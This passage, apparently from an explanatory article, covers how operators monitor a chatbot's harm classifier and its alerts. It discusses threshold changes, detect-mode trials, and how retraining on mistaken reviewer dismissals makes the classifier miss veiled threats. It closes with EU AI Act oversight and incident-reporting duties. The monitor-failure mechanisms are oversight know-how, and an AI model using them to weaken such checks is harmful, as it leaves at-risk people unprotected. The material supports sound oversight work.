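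The next step is a trial on live traffic, like AWS's "detect mode", in which the software records what the new threshold would flag but sends no extra alerts. This is safe for messages that are merely rude, but it would be wrong to leave a newly flagged message about threats or self-harm unread for two weeks. Someone other than the regular reviewers should read those flags the same day. The trial won't show how the regular reviewers would cope with the extra alerts, but the company could find out by introducing the new threshold on one shift first.

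One named person should be responsible for any decision to change the threshold, and for missed incidents as well as workload. If they are responsible only for clearing the queue, raising the threshold will always look like an improvement to them. They should record the reason for each change and the expected result. An entry might read: "Lowered to 0.70 on 3 March. Audit found three threats between 0.70 and 0.80. Expect 25 more alerts a week. Review on 1 June, or sooner if the supplier updates the classifier."

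Because the forecast is in writing, the company can check it in June. If it gets 90 extra alerts a week and no more real threats, it should reconsider the change. A review date matters even more for an emergency change. If a faulty update floods the queue one night and somebody raises the threshold to 0.95, the new threshold should expire within hours unless the owner renews it.

### When dismissals become training labels

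Reviewers steadily label conversations, and an operator may want to retrain its classifier on them. If a reviewer labels a conversation wrongly, the retrained classifier can keep repeating the mistake.

Suppose the company receives 20 veiled threats a month and 12 of them raise an alert. Reviewers wrongly dismiss nine and act on three. If the company trains the classifier on these decisions, with nine veiled threats labelled harmless and three labelled dangerous, the classifier will probably score such messages lower. The next month, perhaps only four of 20 raise an alert and reviewers act on one, down from three. The company's figures would still show an improvement, because the classifier's output matches reviewers' decisions more often and fewer alerts are dismissed. The 16 threats that raise no alert can't produce labels to correct the mistake.

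A dismissal may also have nothing to do with whether the message was a threat. The reviewer may have dismissed the alert because a colleague had already cancelled the visit, because the evidence was too weak to act on, or because her shift was ending. The company should therefore ask her separately whether the message was a threat and what she did about it, and use only the first answer for training.

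A team that retrains its classifier on reviewed alerts should also include conversations from the random audits, because the alerts all come from above the old threshold. A second reviewer should check a share of the dismissed alerts before they are used for training. The team also needs a separate test set of conversations that people labelled without seeing any score.

### What the EU AI Act requires

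The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this monitoring, mainly for "high-risk" systems. Four of its articles are most relevant here.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents |
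| 72 | Provider | Plan and carry out the collection and analysis of data on how the system performs in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if somebody has died |

The term "serious incident" covers fewer events than an alert system looks for. It applies only when the AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A threat that a reviewer noticed in time would not normally count. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure automation bias, although an operator could do so by planting test cases with misleading scores.

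Many chatbots are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the areas in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and migration. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that not every system in those areas is high-risk. A chatbot that ranks job applicants probably would be, but one that books broadband engineers would not. The broadband company still has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. That rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

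The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the dates in July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. These duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The amendments set no new date for Articles 72 and 73, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system start only on the later dates, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

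The amendments also affect bias alerts through a new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require anyone to look for bias.

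Like California's Adam's Law, the four articles in the table set no minimum sensitivity. They also set no maximum false-positive rate or limit on alerts per reviewer. Their only numerical requirements are time limits. The Digital Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent is no more specific. It calls for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and counts them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, which could include numerical limits. A provider that followed the published standards would be legally presumed to comply with the Act.
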